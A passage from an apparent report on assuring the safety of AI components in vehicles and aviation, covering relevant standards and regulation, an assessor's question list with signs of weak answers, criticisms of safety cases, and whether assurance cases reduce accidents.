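For road vehicles, ISO 21448 requires developers to find the conditions in which a function's limitations could cause harm and to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers AI in vehicles. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case but largely lets the developer choose the design and tests.

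ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) applies across industries. It distinguishes using AI inside a safety function, using conventional safety functions to protect equipment that AI controls, and using AI to design safety functions. The shuttle's detector is an example of the first, and its ranging program would be an example of the second if a learned planner drove the shuttle. TR 5469 is a technical report and contains no requirements. The first part of its successor, TS 22440, will contain them, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN.

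In aviation, SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing ED-324/ARP6983. EUROCAE's *WG-114* describes it as a process standard, one for how developers build and certify a product. The European aviation regulator, EASA (2026), wants evidence that an AI-based system performs its function safely within its declared domain. This includes evidence about data, robustness, configuration control and monitoring. The effort should match the risk, so a tool may need no qualification of its own if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. EASA's first regulatory proposal covers systems that assist or cooperate with people, and a second will adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

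Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Lawmakers postponed this requirement, partly so that companies would have the necessary standards first (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026). For aircraft and type-approved road vehicles, the Act applies mainly through each sector's own rules, and EASA wrote its first proposal in response to the Act.

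| Document | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Standard, published in 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Specification, published in December 2024 |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard, third edition published in 2023 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Report, published in January 2024; comments on a draft part of TS 22440 closed in April 2026 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Due in June 2026; still listed as a draft in July |
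| EASA's first regulatory proposal | Published in November 2025; responses to comments still pending in September 2026 |
| EASA's concept paper, proposed issue 3 | Draft guidance; comments closed in August 2026 |
| Article 15 of the AI Act | Applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI embedded in products |

### An assessor's questions

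EASA suggests questions that regulators can ask applicants. The list below contains adapted versions of those questions and others about reliability, each with a sign of a weak answer.

| Question | Sign of a weak answer |
|---|---|
| 1. What is the system for, and where must it not operate? | The limits are words such as "good light" that no sensor can check |
| 2. How could the component contribute to harm, and how good must it therefore be? | The requirement comes from a benchmark |
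| 3. What counts as a failure, and per what? | "99.9 percent reliable", with no unit |
| 4. Where did the test data come from, and who labelled them? | The team split one collection at random into training and test data |
| 5. Which version did the team test, how often, and in which conditions? | One average, or a version no longer in use |
| 6. What happens when the component is wrong? | "The backup will catch it", with no count of joint failures |
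| 7. What must a person do, and how quickly? | An operator watches for hours and takes over within a second |
| 8. How would the operator notice a decline after release? | Customers would complain |
| 9. Which changes would make the evidence invalid? | The team calls every update minor |
| 10. Who tried to prove the case wrong, and what did they find? | Nobody outside the team, or nothing |
| 11. May the assessor see the raw records? | The team offers only a summary |

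The order matters because later answers depend on earlier ones. Suppose the maintenance assistant's developers report that it answered 98 percent of 5,000 test questions correctly. This answers question 5 well, but if they have not decided whether an outdated procedure counts as a failure (question 3), the assessor cannot tell what the 98 percent means. It then makes sense to send the case back instead of examining the statistics.

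On question 7, EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The assessor should ask for a trial in which ordinary operators face an unexpected failure after a normal shift of uneventful supervision.

### Criticisms and replies

Critics worry most that people who write a safety case will look for evidence that the system is safe. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. Those involved had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the case as paperwork. Leveson, the developer of STPA, argued in 2011 that analysts should avoid this bias by trying to show that a system is unsafe.

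Bloomfield and colleagues respond by writing the doubts into the case as defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe a claim is false, such as a log of the camera channel repeatedly missing people with ladders. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, such as finding that all 2,995 encounters took place in June. Whoever writes the case must answer each defeater with new evidence or a changed claim. Reviewers can also write a counter-case, an argument that the claim is false. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops at which outside experts looked for defeaters in their templates.

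Listing doubts explicitly helps only if the list includes the serious ones. A team under pressure can list ten easy objections, answer them all and look thorough. The shuttle's owners could reduce this risk by paying an independent reviewer to find defeaters, and by letting the person who raised a doubt decide whether the team has resolved it.

A second criticism is false precision. Some methods assign a confidence to every claim and calculate a total. Ten independent sub-claims with a confidence of 0.95 each give a total of 0.60. If the same material is grouped into five sub-claims, again at 0.95 each, the total is 0.77, although the evidence has not changed. In 2017, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway reviewed proposed methods of this kind and showed that they can give implausible results. Bloomfield and colleagues call calculating confidence "very much a research topic" and expect most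 teams to judge in words whether any serious doubt remains. This criticism does not apply to the test result itself, where the 95 percent has a definite meaning if the assumptions hold.

Sound evidence can also be irrelevant to the claim it is meant to support. Researchers can prove that small changes to an image's pixels will not alter a network's answer, although the National Academies judge verification methods to be orders of magnitude behind current perception models in scale. Such a proof might support a claim about small sensor disturbances, but not one about fog. The National Academies point out that simple pixel changes often cannot represent real shifts such as a change in the weather. A written side claim makes the mismatch easier to notice, because its author has to explain why resistance to pixel changes would imply resistance to fog.

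### Do assurance cases make systems safer?

There is little empirical evidence on whether assurance cases make systems safer, and no well-known study compares accident rates in similar systems with and without them. Historical comparisons are hard to interpret. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil installations after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988, but it also moved responsibility for offshore safety to a different regulator and required new safety equipment. A later fall in accidents could have come from any of these changes.

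A direct trial of assurance cases would have to be very large. Suppose sites like the shuttle's have one injury every ten years, and a good assurance case halves that rate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 460 shuttle-years with assurance cases and another 460 without them.

A smaller experiment could test the review process. Researchers could plant known errors in several safety cases, such as results from a test of the wrong software version, and count how many errors assessors find with and without a list of doubts. This would show whether the list helps assessors notice bad arguments. Noticing them is probably necessary to prevent accidents, but not sufficient.
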